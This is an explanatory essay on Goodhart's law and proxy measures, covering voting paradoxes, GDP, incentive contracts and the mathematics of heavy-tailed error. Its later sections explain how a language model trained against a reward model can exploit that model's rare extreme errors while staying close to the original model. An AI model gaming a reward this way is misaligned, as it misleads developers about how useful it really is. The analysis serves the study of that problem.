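Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose that three people rank three hospitals, best first:

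Priya: A, B, C

Tom: B, C, A

Ruth: C, A, B

Priya and Ruth prefer A to B, Priya and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Ruth prefer C to A. Each hospital loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's ranking is circular.

The same three rankings show why a cleverer method won't help. Call a group decisive if the result follows its members whenever they agree, and suppose Priya and Tom together are decisive. Both prefer B to C, so the result puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with only Priya's ranking of that pair, since Tom and Ruth both prefer C. If it doesn't, A is no higher than C and so is below B, an order that Tom prefers but Priya and Ruth don't. Either way, one person has prevailed over everyone else on a pair of hospitals, and because only the rankings of that pair may count, the same person will prevail on it every time. A further step in the proof extends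 this to all pairs. Everyone together is decisive, by the unanimity condition, so repeatedly splitting the group in this way eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

A method that works in practice therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Suppose voters award 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Three people rank the hospitals A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two who ranked C second move it to last, A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Alternatively, the ministry can limit itself to questions where people's rankings follow a pattern. If the options are budget sizes, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite size, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking.

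Arrow's theorem also covers a ministry that knows only the order of the hospitals on survival, comfort and waiting times, with the three qualities in place of the three people. A weighted index escapes the theorem because it uses amounts as well as order, together with a rate of exchange between them. The equivalent for people is to compare how much each of them gains or loses. Suppose that Priya, Tom and Ruth would have these levels of welfare, on a scale from 0 to 10:

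| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Tom | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruth | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The rankings are the same as before, but there is no longer a circle. A has the highest total, and B is best for whoever does worst. Choosing between those two rules is a moral question, and Arrow's theorem excludes neither.

The scores help only if a point means the same for each person. Doubling all of Tom's scores leaves his ranking and his relative strengths of preference unchanged, but the totals become 22 for A and 26 for B, and B wins. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when people report strengths of preference, if those strengths cannot be compared between people. Most of us do make rough comparisons, such as judging that a man with a broken leg is worse off than a man with a cold. Showing that one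 stranger's 7 out of 10 equals another's is much harder, and developers face the same difficulty when they combine people's ratings of AI answers.

### GDP as a measure of welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. It adds haircuts to steel by using their prices as weights. These weights are reasonable for measuring market output, because people exchange the goods at those rates. But they are a poor guide to welfare, because a parent's care for a child has no price and so counts for nothing, and because prices give more weight to what rich people want, as in the example of the medicine.

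The American economist Simon Kuznets saw early on that people would read too much into national income figures. He produced the first official American estimates, for 1929 to 1932, and the report went to the Senate in January 1934 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020). Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, an essay on the measure's origins, quotes at length from that report, *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934). Kuznets listed what he had left out, including unpaid work in the family and illegal trades such as bootlegging. He warned that a definite figure may make the thing measured seem more precise than it is, and that users read their own ideas of welfare into it. He objected, for example, to the inference that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off.

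Kuznets (1946) later went further in *Problems of Interpretation*, arguing that nobody can add up national income without first deciding what economic activity is for. If its purpose is to satisfy people's wants, the butter a worker eats is a final product. If its purpose is only to increase the country's capacity to produce, the butter is an input, like coal in a furnace, and counting both it and the worker's output would count it twice. In wartime, one could argue for counting weapons as a final product too. Kuznets also thought society should judge an economy mainly by net income, which subtracts the wear on buildings and machines. GDP is a gross figure and doesn't subtract this wear.

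His figures were very useful for managing a slump, which is what the Senate wanted them for. Policy Research in Macroeconomics gives the example of a £100 billion fall in GDP. If each extra pound of public spending raises GDP by £2.50, the government needs to spend £40 billion to restore the lost output. GDP's omission of housework doesn't affect that calculation.

Even where governments report GDP honestly, it can diverge from welfare. The UN expert group notes that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic, after years of strong GDP growth. But the group also credits growth with helping people live longer by paying for hospitals and schools. GDP is therefore some guide to welfare, but not enough to judge a country by. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi had already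 concluded that official statistics should shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being and consider whether that well-being can last.

The UN Secretary-General appointed the expert group, which included Stiglitz, in May 2025. A year later it proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, from household income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness and air pollution. The group added that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics".

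A dashboard needs no weights, but when health improves and air quality worsens, it cannot show whether the country is better off overall. The group therefore saw GDP's single figure as a strength, and it feared that a dashboard alone would be too complex to guide public debate. It recommended developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on any, so they offered two as illustrations. The first adjusts household income for inequality, raising the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for the rest. The second also lowers the figure when health, the environment or another chosen part of life falls short of a benchmark. For most of these parts of life, the group had no good estimate of how much people would give up for an improvement, so it could not set their weights.

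Governments disagree about this as well. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and others wanted a single index, according to a paper sent to member states in September 2026 after more than 160 submissions (United Nations, 2026). Meanwhile, countries are starting with the separate indicators. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31, and Britain tracks 59 of its own. Several of the group's indicators appear two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter. International rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, give more attention to well-being and sustainability and are due to be fully implemented by 2030. Under the UN's timetable, talks between governments resume on 10 November 2026, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

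## By what routes does a target break its measure?

An index with well-chosen weights can still fail once somebody uses it to make decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant call their four kinds of failure regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their set-up, a regulator (anyone who uses a measure to decide something) cares about the goal G but sees only the measure M, and accepts only the options that reach some threshold on M. A university that admits every applicant who scores 85 or more is a regulator. A regulator benefits from knowing which kind of failure it faces, because the remedy for one can make another worse.

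### Regressional: selecting for luck

Regressional failure can happen even when nobody cheats or misunderstands how the world works. If the measure is the goal plus some random noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck.

Suppose that pupils' real command of a syllabus averages 60 points, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10, and that luck on the day typically adds or subtracts 5. If both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the best estimate of a pupil's real command is:

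expected G = 60 + 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) × (M − 60) = 60 + 0.8 × (M − 60)

Pupils who score 85 therefore have an average real command of only 80. Luck averages zero over all pupils but 5 points among those who score 85, because pupils with a real command of 80 are much more common than those with 90.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest of the four failures, because the university should still admit the highest scorers and only has to expect less of them than their scores suggest. For a more accurate estimate, it can apply the formula or set a second test, on which the pupils who scored 85 will average about 80, since their luck will not carry over. This assumes that the test does not occasionally produce enormous errors, which can make the very top scores nearly all luck.

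### Extremal: leaving the range where the relation held

A hard search for high values of M can also turn up cases unlike those in which people first saw M and G move together. Suppose a ministry is looking for the best school to copy and judges schools by how much homework they set. Pupils who do h hours a week learn 10h − 0.5h² points' worth of material, but the ministry doesn't know this. In most schools pupils do 1 to 4 hours and learn 9.5 to 32 points, so each extra hour seems to add about 7.5 points. A search through fifty schools might find one that sets 5 hours, where pupils learn 37.5 points. A search through fifty thousand might find one that sets 20 hours, where the ministry would expect pupils to learn about 150 points but they learn nothing.

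Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the ministry's straight line was too simple. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relation itself changes beyond some point. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design speed, so the highest readings go with more damage than anyone would predict from the lower ones. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the scheme, uses basketball as an example. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

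The remedy is to choose an option that scores well but still resembles the cases already observed, or to study some extreme cases before choosing one. This contradicts the advice for regressional failure, which is always to choose the option with the top score. A ministry therefore needs to know whether its top school is lucky or a different kind of place, and it cannot learn that from M alone.

### Causal: moving the measure without the goal

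In both of these cases the regulator only chose among existing options. Causal failure arises when the regulator changes the options. MIRI's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up the game.

Suppose pupils who understand history write longer answers, and examiners give longer answers more marks. A school that trains everyone to fill two pages will raise its marks but break the link between marks and understanding. Or suppose two tests correlate partly because both reward exam technique. If a teacher trains the whole class in technique, the pupils will no longer differ much in it, so a pupil's result on one test will be a weaker guide to their result on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant, who use this example of the two tests, add that the pupils need not be worse off. They also note that a regulator can understand a relation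 perfectly and still upset it. For example, building a great many windmills where the wind is strongest will slow the wind.

Before paying to raise the measure M, a regulator should test whether raising it also raises the goal G, ideally with an experiment. Sometimes it can avoid causal failure by selecting on existing values of M instead of trying to change them. A school that coaches pupils to raise their test scores faces causal failure, unlike a university that selects applicants on the scores they already have.

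### Adversarial: other people's aims

Other people may know which measure the regulator will use and act in advance to benefit from it. Suppose a ministry buys textbooks based on a panel's scores, which reflect quality and, to some extent, appearance. A publisher prints its most profitable titles on glossy paper and the rest on plain. Appearance and profit were unrelated before, but now the ministry's preference for high scores also favours the publisher's profits, even though nobody has falsified a score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of case as the closest to Campbell's law.

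The regulator can also create the problem by paying for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and then, when the corpses piled up, offered one cent per tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the city ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless rats and the rat population surged.

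A regulator can try to keep its measure secret, but people usually work it out, and strangers can't use a secret standard to coordinate. The regulator can also pay for more inspection or attach smaller rewards to good scores. Economists have studied this last remedy most closely.

### Do the four routes survive their critics?

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law. A seven-foot player is still better on average than a six-foot one, so height has not become a worse guide. In the test example, an extra point at the top of the scale still adds 0.8 of a point of expected command, as it does in the middle. The objection is sound, and it also counts against Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse.

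The post concedes in passing that scores track command less closely among top scorers, because correlations shrink within a narrow range of scores. In the example, the correlation between score and command is 0.89 across all pupils but only about 0.53 among the top-scoring 1 per cent. But it would be lower in that group even if nobody used the scores for anything. Manheim and Garrabrant accept in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, so they can grant the point about the name and keep the warning about luck.

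The post also argues that "adversarial" is too broad. One of its examples is a tax that takes 10 per cent of a person's whole income if that income is at or below a limit, and 15 per cent of the whole if it is above. If the limit is £50,000, a person who earns exactly that keeps £45,000, while a person who earns £51,000 keeps £43,350. People near the limit have a reason to earn less, but they deceive nobody by doing so. Executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, by contrast, received bonuses for reporting higher earnings and inflated their reports. A smoother tax schedule would solve the tax problem, but false accounts need an auditor.

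Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had always thought the adversarial category less clear than the others. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The examples above fit his argument. The publisher exploited a flaw in the panel's scores, and the people of Hanoi raised the number of tails without reducing the number of rats. The scheme therefore works better as three mechanisms, any of which an opponent can exploit, than as four parallel routes.

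It has a gap, since it assumes that the regulator has a definite goal. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a 2023 follow-up, adds confusion about the goal and a preference for data that are easy to get to the list of causes. The physicist J. E. Hirsch, for instance, recommended his index of a scientist's contributions partly because anyone could find it quickly by sorting papers in a database by number of citations. A better understanding of noise or incentives will not help a hiring committee that has not decided what counts as a contribution.

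### One bonus, two tasks

Economists came to the subject by asking why many employees receive a fixed wage, when simple models of incentives imply that firms should pay for measured results far more often than they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by supposing that a job contains several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their example was the American argument over whether to pay teachers by test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers paid by scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

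In a simple version of the model, a teacher spends t₁ hours a day on basic skills and t₂ hours on reasoning. The employer sees only a test of basic skills, whose result is t₁ plus luck, and pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each point. The teacher chooses her hours to make her pay, minus the personal cost of the work, as large as possible. With an invented cost function:

cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

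The last two terms mean that she enjoys some of each kind of teaching. The term ½t₁t₂ means that the tasks compete, because each hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. She adds hours to each task until another hour would cost her exactly what it pays:

t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = b

t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0

Without a bonus, she spends 4 hours each on basic skills and reasoning. With a bonus of 3, she spends 8 hours on basic skills and 2 on reasoning, giving up half an hour of reasoning for every extra hour on basic skills. She works longer in total, as the supporters expected, but she also neglects reasoning, which is what the opponents feared.

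If the teacher does not mind uncertain pay, the best bonus is the value of another hour on basic skills minus half the value of another hour on reasoning. If those hours are worth 4 and 6 to the employer, the bonus should be 1, and if they are worth 4 and 8, it should be zero. If they are worth 4 and 10, it should be −1, so the employer should penalise good test results even though it values basic skills. But a teacher can easily produce worse results on purpose, so this penalty would backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that the best policy can then be to offer no incentive, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

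Their general formula, for a teacher who may also dislike risk, is:

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of another hour on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly an hour on a task becomes harder for the teacher as she does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder it becomes as she does more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the half-hour lost in the example. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the test. The best bonus is smaller when the test is noisier, because the employer has to compensate her for the risk. If the two tasks help each other, perhaps because fluent arithmetic makes reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

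An employer can also change the jobs instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for reasoning. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which may be hard for a teacher who wants pupils to reason about fractions.

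### When a fixed wage beats every bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result, that even the smallest bonus does harm under three conditions. The teacher must find an hour on either task equally tiring, and so care only about the total number of hours. The unmeasured task must be essential, so that a pupil who never learns to reason has gained nothing of value. And the teacher must be willing to do some work without extra pay. Economists had usually assumed that employees do nothing unless they are paid for results, which is a harmless assumption when there is one task but not when there are two.

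Suppose the teacher is happy to work 8 hours a day for her salary and does not mind how she divides them. The employer asks for 4 hours on each task, and she agrees. If the value of her work is t₁ × t₂, it is 4 × 4 = 16. Now the employer adds a bonus of a penny for each test point. An hour on basic skills is as tiring as before but pays slightly more than an hour on reasoning, so she moves all her time to basic skills. Even if she also works a ninth hour, the value of her work is 9 × 0 = 0. A penalty on test points would make her drop basic skills instead. The fixed wage is therefore best, even if luck does not affect test scores and the teacher does not mind risk.

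Holmstrom and Milgrom applied the result to building contractors, whose contracts for home improvements rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. They suggested that this is because homeowners also want courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check the quality of standardised work, often do reward punctuality.

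A penny is enough to ruin the teacher's work because she doesn't care at all how she spends her time. Most teachers do care, and the teacher in the earlier example shifted her hours gradually. The proof shows that a fixed wage can be best, but before applying that result, a school would need to know how far its own teachers would shift their hours. In a review of the research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reported the broader prediction that employers will avoid pay for performance where workers can easily move effort between tasks.

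Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their model in fast food. Burger chains owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value because someone else owns it, whereas a franchisee gains from protecting that value. The pattern fits the model well, though the chains may have had other reasons for it.

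### Why correlation is not enough

Employers often choose a measure because it correlates with what they want. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) studied contracts that reward something other than the employer's real objective. He showed that these contracts generally fall short of the ideal, even for employees who do not mind risk, and that their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A measure that correlates with the goal can still be a poor incentive if the effort that raises the measure does not also advance the goal.

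Suppose that a school can reward a teacher for test scores or for an inspector's rating of one lesson. These are the effects of her time, with invented numbers:

| | Real command | Test score | Inspector's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of drilling adds | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| An hour of teaching adds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with real command | – | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The test correlates closely with real command because children from well-off homes do well on both, whatever the teacher does. The rating correlates weakly because the inspector may see an unusually good or bad lesson. An employer who looked only at the correlations would choose the test and get drilling. A bonus for the rating would encourage teaching, but would also make the teacher's pay depend partly on luck. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes performance measures by two properties,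 distortion and risk. Here the test has more distortion and the rating has more risk.

Keystrokes were presumably a good measure of useful typing until the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric began paying its typists for each one. As John and colleagues retell it, the typists then apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

### One mechanism for brains, markets and evolution?

Typists and rat-breeders act deliberately, but John and colleagues argued that the same thing can happen where nobody intends it. They proposed a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The regulator and the agents need not be people, or even conscious. A pressure towards failure arises if the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the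 goal. Rewards or selection will then favour whatever raises the proxy most with the fewest resources.

Addiction is an example from the brain. To decide which actions deserve time and attention, the brain uses dopamine signals as a rough estimate of their value. Many addictive drugs act on dopamine directly, so they strengthen the neural connections behind drug-taking regardless of how the drug affects the person's health. In the theory's terms, the agents are patterns in the brain that represent possible actions, and they compete for reinforcement without deliberately gaming anything.

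One example from evolution is the race among newborn opossums for their mother's teats. She may have more young than teats, and one researcher watched 18 newborns compete for 13. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test of quality, with speed as the proxy. The young are born with exceptionally strong forearms, so a weak one that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival. Sometimes the regulator responds and a contest develops. In primates, luteinizing hormone originally helped the mother's body judge whether an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers came to require more, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. John and colleagues call such a cycle a proxy treadmill and compare it to grade inflation.

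In markets, the mechanism resembles the multitask model. A sales department that counts telephone calls will get many short calls and fewer sales. If the firm loses enough sales, it goes bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to notice. John and colleagues think that such pressure on a regulator limits proxy failure wherever the pressure exists. They also think that proxies are almost unavoidable, because regulators cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence, but still have to choose. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, an earlier paper, gives the example of journal editors who want to know whether other researchers can replicate a result, but have to accept or reject the study before anyone has tried.

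The theory explains why such different cases look alike, but it is hard to test. It predicts a pressure that constraints may or may not hold back, so it fits both a proxy that fails and one that survives. To test it, someone would have to measure the pressure and the constraints before seeing whether the proxy fails. Its most definite claim is that more complex systems are more prone to failure, and John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested this.

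In one of the commentaries published with the article, *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, Fernández-Dols (2024) objected to classifying proxies as failures or successes at all. He argued that most proxies are attempts to translate an abstract goal with several meanings into one concrete measure, and that this is impossible. The objection is serious for goals such as good education or scientific progress, which John and colleagues agree can be difficult to define. It is weaker for Hanoi, where officials wanted to reduce the number of rats and the number increased.

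Another difficulty is that a peahen choosing a mate, or a circuit in the brain, has no goal in the ordinary sense. John and colleagues defend the word "goal" as a concise way to describe systems that behave as if they had one, but they accept that any claim of failure depends on which goal the observer has in mind. The sweetener aspartame, for instance, sets off taste receptors that evolved to detect energy-rich food. That defeats the receptors' purpose, but dieters buy aspartame because it tastes sweet and adds few calories.

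It is also doubtful that the two conditions are enough. A rule of thumb such as "buy the brand you recognise" is a proxy too, and a shopper can follow it for years without making it less reliable. Perhaps it lasts because the person who relies on the rule has no reason to cheat it, and it would become much less reliable once manufacturers learned of it and bought more advertising. That would make a conflict of interest the missing condition. Addiction is a problem for this suggestion, though, because the drug-taker's brain contains no second party with opposing interests.

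Pressure on the regulator does not guarantee a better measure either. Bankruptcy removes a firm that counts the wrong thing, but someone still has to think of the right thing to count. Many public institutions do not face bankruptcy, so a ministry can reward the wrong number for decades. John and colleagues expected proxy failure to be most persistent and far-reaching where regulators face few constraints, as in some human institutions.

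## How hard can an imperfect measure be pushed before it misleads?

A ministry that uses test scores to pick out the weakest tenth of its schools puts little pressure on the scores. If it searches 10,000 schools for a single one to copy, it puts a great deal of pressure on them. Whether the measure still works depends on what its errors look like, and researchers have studied this with a very simple model:

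M = G + discrepancy

The ministry ranks the schools by M and accepts the highest-ranked share. The smaller that share, the greater the optimisation pressure.

### When the score flatters but selection still helps

Suppose that the true quality of schools, G, follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The discrepancy is also normal, averages 0 and is independent of G, so knowing a school's quality gives no clue to its discrepancy. If ρ is the correlation between M and G, the rule from the pupils' test gives a school that scores m an expected quality of:

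expected G = ρ² × m

With a correlation of 0.7, scores have a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top school out of 1,000 scores about 4.6. Its expected quality is 0.49 × 4.6, or about 2.3, which is half its score. But a school picked at random would average 0, and the best school, if the ministry could see quality directly, would average 3.24. Choosing by score therefore still achieves 70 per cent of the possible gain.

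Searching more schools widens the gap between the top school's score and its expected quality, but it also raises that expected quality. The top-scoring school out of a million would score about 6.9 and have an expected quality of about 3.4.

### When harder selection finds only flukes

Now suppose that the measure is exact except that one school in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 undeserved points, perhaps through a clerical error. The correlation between M and G is about 0.95, so judged by correlation, this measure is much better than the last one. The table shows the average quality of the schools the ministry accepts, with the last column giving the result for a normal discrepancy with the same correlation for comparison.

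| Schools accepted | Average G with flukes | Average G with a normal discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| Top 1% | 2.43 | 2.54 |
| Top 0.2% | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| Top 0.1% | about 0 | 3.21 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.75 | 3.77 |

Nearly all the flukes are in the top 10 per cent, but they make up only a hundredth of that group and do little harm. They make up a tenth of the top 1 per cent, half of the top 0.2 per cent and nearly all of the top 0.1 per cent. Choosing the top 0.1 per cent is therefore little better than choosing schools by lottery. The ministry would have done better with the measure that had a correlation of only 0.7, whose top 0.1 per cent average about 2.4.

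Quality recovers in the last row because every fluke adds exactly 10 points, so a ministry that accepts only one school in 10,000 is choosing the best of the schools that had one. The damage lasts under any amount of pressure only if the errors have no such ceiling.

### How the tail of the discrepancy decides the outcome

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare, extreme values are. The normal distribution has a light tail. A value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times rarer than one more than 2 above it, and a value more than 8 above is about 50 billion times rarer than one more than 4 above. Under a power law, doubling the threshold always makes values above it rarer by the same factor, such as eight. Statisticians call a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as a power law's does.

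El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this difference can determine whether selection helps or harms. They tracked the correlation between M and G among the top scorers as the accepted share shrinks towards zero. They assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal in all but one of their theorems.

When both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top scorers falls toward zero as the ministry becomes more selective, but extremely slowly. By their rough formula, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the ministry accepts fewer than about one school in 50 billion. The average quality of the accepted schools keeps rising throughout.

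Next, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the average quality of accepted schools rises to about 0.86 as the ministry becomes more selective, then stays there once it accepts fewer than about 14 per cent of schools. Exponential errors that pass some point exceed it by the same amount on average, wherever the point is. Raising the threshold further therefore selects schools with larger errors but the same mix of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection neither raises nor lowers average quality.

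If the discrepancy follows a power law instead, average quality rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. Suppose that errors twice as large are eight times rarer. Errors above any large value x then average 1.5x. The ministry accepts schools that score at least 10. A school with a quality of 1 needs an error of at least 9, so accepted schools of that quality have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. A school with a quality of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so for accepted schools of that quality the average error and average score are both 15. Among the accepted schools, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and raising the threshold favours them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law.

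Sometimes the goal has a heavy tail too, because a few schools really are extraordinary. If the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, very high scores are mostly deserved, and the correlation among the top scorers rises towards 1. If the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, though this may take a lot of pressure. In one of their examples, with a very accurate measure, the correlation turned negative only beyond about the top one in four million.

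### A rule of thumb for when to stop

From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew a rule about the smallest share that it is safe to accept:

smallest share = √(1 ÷ ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share the ministry can safely select is the top 48 per cent (the source gives about 49), so it should do little more than discard the bottom half. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe share is 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, the ministry would need a correlation of 0.99995.

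These figures assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a finite variance and a heavy tail, and that the goal has a limited range. Without those assumptions, the rule can be far too cautious. For a correlation of 0.7 it gives 102 per cent, which rules out any selection, yet with normal errors the best of 1,000 schools was worth 2.3. For the measure with flukes it gives 32 per cent, yet the top 1 per cent did better than the top 10 per cent.

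The rule also concerns the correlation among the accepted schools, not their quality. With the flukes included, that correlation is only 0.08 within the top 10 per cent and −0.78 within the top 1 per cent. The negative figure is a reason not to narrow the selection much further, but the selection up to that point has been worthwhile. The rule still shows that a correlation of 0.9 gives little protection when nobody knows what the tail looks like.

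### When a penalty for straying does not help

Training an AI system applies pressure differently, because it changes how often the system produces each answer. When developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer x, with probability Q(x) under the original model and P(x) under the new one, it adds up:

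P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping a system close to the original can fail to stop it from finding the reward model's worst errors if those errors have a heavy tail.

Suppose the original model gives an answer with an undeserved reward of at least 1,000 once in a billion times. If training raises that to once in 100, the average reward goes up by at least 10, and the penalty is about 0.15. Under the power law above, errors of at least a million occur once in a billion billion times. Raising that to once in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the penalty is only about 0.0003. The average reward can therefore be made as high as desired, with almost no penalty, if the system behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something with an extremely high reward. If the errors had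 an exponential tail instead, using rarer, larger errors would not reduce the penalty, which would be about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues call a system "catastrophic" if it earns a very high reward but is no more useful than the original, so the term does not imply a disaster. They proved that such systems exist, but not that training will find them. They also proved that if the goal has no upper limit, and the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty makes the system better without limit.

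Capping the reward would remove its heavy tail, but sometimes the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares. Its profits and losses can be extreme, and a capped reward would give it no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. Tests often overstate the quality of some kinds of school more than others, and people who game a measure usually have something to hide. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which light tails do not help without independence. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the measure is exact for very good and very bad schools. For schools with a quality between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 requires either a quality of 10, which is 10 standard deviations from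 the mean, or a middling school with an error of about 9, which is only 4.5. The second is far more common, so nearly all the highest scorers are schools with a quality of at most 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worst case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse schools. As the ministry selects more strictly, the average quality of the accepted schools falls without limit.

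Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption of independence and defined four outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises indefinitely:

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Average G of top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
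| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The example with a correlation of 0.7 and normal errors is benign in the new scheme, which defines "strong" differently from the 2024 paper. Independent power-law errors were strong in that paper because the correlation turned negative, but they are weak in the new scheme because average quality returns to the ordinary level rather than falling to the minimum.

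Majka and El-Mhamdi then worked through two kinds of dependence. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, failure remains benign, and the dependence only changes how much of a high score reflects the goal. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.5. If the two are independent, raising a high threshold by one point adds about 0.67 of a point of quality. If better schools tend to get larger discrepancies, with a covariance of 0.3, it adds 0.62, because more of each high score comes from the discrepancy. With a covariance of −0.3 it adds 0.78, because the measure tends to underrate good schools, so they have to be better to reach the same score.

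In their other example, quality cannot fall below 0 and averages 1, while the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest for the worst schools. Raising the threshold drives average quality towards 0, which is strong failure. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible discrepancy, their formula gives an average quality of about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one. The heaviness of the tail therefore doesn't reliably predict how bad things will get, because it also matters which candidates get the large errors.

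All four labels describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, and nobody selects that hard in practice. The measure with flukes counts as "no failure" because beyond the top 0.1 per cent the ministry is choosing among flukes by their true quality, but a ministry that stops at the top 0.1 per cent gets no benefit from this.

### Objectives that leave something out

A measure can also fail without random errors, because it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several things and gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each thing, but resources are limited, so eventually the machine can increase one only by reducing another.

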